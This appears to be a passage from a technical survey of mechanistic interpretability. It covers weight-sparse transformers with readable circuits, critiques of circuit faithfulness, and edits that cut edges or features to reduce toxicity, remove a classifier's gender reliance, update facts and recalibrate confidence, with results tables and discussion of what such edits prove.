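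Haklay and colleagues tested a similar agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, on six circuits that people had already explained. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, but its explanations matched the published ones only about as well as those the same model wrote from a single prompt and a fixed set of results. Agreement with published explanations is also weak evidence of the agent's ability, because Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised at least one of the circuits and could guess the roles in others from superficial cues. In some disagreements, the agent's explanation was more accurate than the published one.

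### Models trained to have readable circuits

Another approach is to train the model so that its circuits are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every update. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore connects to only a few others, and an edge can be a single weight instead of everything one head sends another.

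They tested the models on 20 simple coding tasks and learned a mask for each task to find the smallest circuit that reached a target loss. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model with the same overall loss.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine edges, determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron in the first MLP block responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

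A good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs, and the explanation of a second circuit did. To decide how many brackets should close a list, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares this average with a threshold. The average shrinks as the text grows, so the model should fail to close the second bracket of a very long nested list. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model add an extra closing bracket to a flat list. Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions in the complete model, and long lists also misled dense models of similar ability.

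Explaining each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time, including removing leftover nodes by hand. Compute is a larger obstacle, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it for training and use as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed size, greater sparsity makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Gao and colleagues do not expect the approach to reach the most capable models. They also reported preliminary results from training sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations so that a change to a readable node in a sparse model could be carried over to the dense model.

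Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the smaller circuits on most tasks but questioned whether they show what the model does. In one test, the circuit had to perform a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes.

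Another task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". In the prompts used for the search, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could choose a pronoun that matched the first person's gender or one opposite to the second person's. The full model answered correctly on 81% of prompts where both people had the same gender, so it must usually have used the first rule. Drori repeated the search 100 times, and many of the resulting circuits used the second rule. These findings concern the search, not sparse training itself. Drori replaced removed activations with zeros, but thinks that using averages, as Gao and colleagues did, may give more faithful circuits.

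Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain individual weights without first choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short program to predict where in a text the removal would matter. They then restored the weight only at those places, on text the language model had not seen. An explanation passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. Only about 15% of the nonzero weights passed in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, compared with 1.5% in its dense counterpart.

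A readable sparse model may also work differently from the dense model it replaces. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made a trained GPT-2's attention sparse and compared the most important heads before and after. The two sets of heads overlapped more than expected by chance, but only partly.

### Cutting edges to reduce toxic text

If we know which components carry a behaviour, changing them might remove the behaviour and leave everything else alone. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, tried this on toxic text in GPT-2 small. They learned a mask over the model's 11,611 edges that kept the loss low on ordinary web text and raised it on toxic forum posts, with a penalty for each edge removed. They were looking for edges whose removal would block the behaviour, rather than a circuit that reproduces it.

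The table compares two such cuts with ordinary fine-tuning on the same goal and with task arithmetic, which fine-tunes a model towards the bad behaviour and then subtracts the change in its weights. A classifier rated the toxicity of the completions from 0 to 1. The hardest prompts are those where the original model's completion scored above 0.9.

| Model | Toxicity, all toxic prompts | Toxicity, hardest prompts | Loss on web text | Loss on web text after a toxic passage |
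|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges set to zero | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges set to their averages | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 4.427 | 4.731 |

The cuts damaged the model's predictions after a toxic passage less than fine-tuning did, but they also removed much less toxicity. Because the methods reduced toxicity by different amounts, the table does not show which one has fewer side effects for a given reduction. The 12-edge cut did beat task arithmetic on every measure of toxic completions and coherence.

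### Removing a classifier's reliance on gender

Marks and colleagues used their sparse feature circuits to correct a classifier without data that showed what was wrong with it. The classifier, built on Pythia-70M, had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed by detecting gender. Marks and colleagues found a circuit of 67 features for the classifier, read examples of text that activated each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, and set those 55 to zero.

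They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, a gender score of 50% means that the classifier's output is unrelated to gender, and the last column gives its accuracy on the group where it did worst.

| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
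| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Concept bottleneck probing, an existing method, trains the classifier on how closely each text matches a list of concepts. Almost none of the neurons were interpretable, so Marks and colleagues could not choose which ones to edit by reading examples. They chose them using the balanced data instead, which gave the neuron edit an advantage, but it still did much worse.

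The removal worked because people could interpret the features, which makes this the clearest case for editing by explanation. It is also an easy case because the classifier performs only one task, so removing gender features could not harm any other use of the model.

### Changing a fact and recalibrating confidence

After knowledge editing changes a fact that a model has learned, the model can often repeat the new fact but fails to use it in a longer chain of reasoning. For example, if an edit changes someone's citizenship, the model's answer to "Who is the head of state of this person's country?" should change too. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, use EAP-IG to find a circuit for the multi-step question, then train small additions to the weight matrices of the modules in that circuit while keeping the rest of the model frozen.

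After the edit, GPT-2 Large answered 50.4% of the multi-step questions correctly, compared with 35.0% for CaKE, which trains on extra multi-step examples, and 24.1% for fine-tuning without a circuit. CaKE recalled the new fact itself more often, 71.7% to 64.9%. On the larger GPT-J, the edited model led CaKE by only about three percentage points on multi-step questions. Accuracy on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, two general tests of knowledge and reasoning, changed by 0.10 and 0.24 points, compared with 0.34 and 1.24 for fine-tuning without a circuit. Each test involved a single edit, so we can't tell from these results what happens after thousands of edits to components that many facts share.

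In *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), the same group asked two 3-billion-parameter models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, to answer questions and then state their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they made a corrupted prompt by replacing the model's answer with the right one. They searched for a circuit using only the cases where this lowered the model's confidence. The metric was the average logit of high numbers, such as 90, minus that of low ones, such as 10.

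To correct the overconfidence, they took the ten highest-ranked components and subtracted part of the average difference between their outputs on the two kinds of prompt. This reduced calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the error fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. On MMLU, it fell by only about 33% and 57%, respectively. Stronger edits eventually made calibration worse. Since the edit acts only after the model has answered, it can't reduce the accuracy of the answers.

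A model can have low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that answers a fifth of the questions correctly and always reports 20% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, is 0.16. When Zhao and colleagues replaced Llama's ten components with averages, the calibration error was 0.018 and the Brier score was 0.161. A model that always reports the same confidence could produce the same scores. A milder edit lowered the Brier score to 0.146, so it probably kept some useful information about individual answers.

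### What a successful edit proves

Part of a behaviour may survive the removal of its circuit because of self-repair. Removing the confidence circuit's 3,000 edges, less than 0.6% of either model's total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the signal. That is strong evidence that the circuit matters, but about a quarter of the signal survived.

The effects of individual components also overlap. For Qwen on PopQA, removing the ten components one at a time reduced the signal by amounts that add up to about 20.3, twice its full value of 10.05. Removing all ten together reduced it by only 8.5. An edit's effect therefore has to be measured on the whole set.

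Whether an edit removes a behaviour can depend on how the behaviour is measured. After Li and colleagues cut 12 edges from a model, its output was less toxic, but its loss on held-out toxic text rose only from 4.954 to 5.027. With 84 edges cut, the loss was 4.895, slightly below the original. The model could still predict toxic text about as well as before, although the method was designed to make it worse at predicting such text.

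The best evidence that the location of an edit matters comes from controls. In the knowledge-editing study, Zhao and colleagues tested 1,000 cases on GPT-2 Large. Updating only their circuit gave 67.7% accuracy on multi-step questions, compared with 15.1% for a random set of edges of the same size and 39.3% for the whole model. The method scored 50.4% on the full benchmark, so these figures are meaningful only in comparison with each other. Arora and colleagues also found that behaviour added to a model by fine-tuning could be traced to about 1% of its weights.

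These controls show that an edit was well placed, but it may still have changed other behaviours. Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and MLP blocks are not specific to one task, so ablating a component can harm untested tasks. Cutting edges or features is more precise, but the knowledge-editing method uses edges only to choose modules and then changes the modules' weights, which affects all their outputs. General benchmarks are a weak check on such damage because corrupting a few dozen related facts would hardly change an average over thousands of unrelated questions. A better check would test related facts and other tasks that use the same components.
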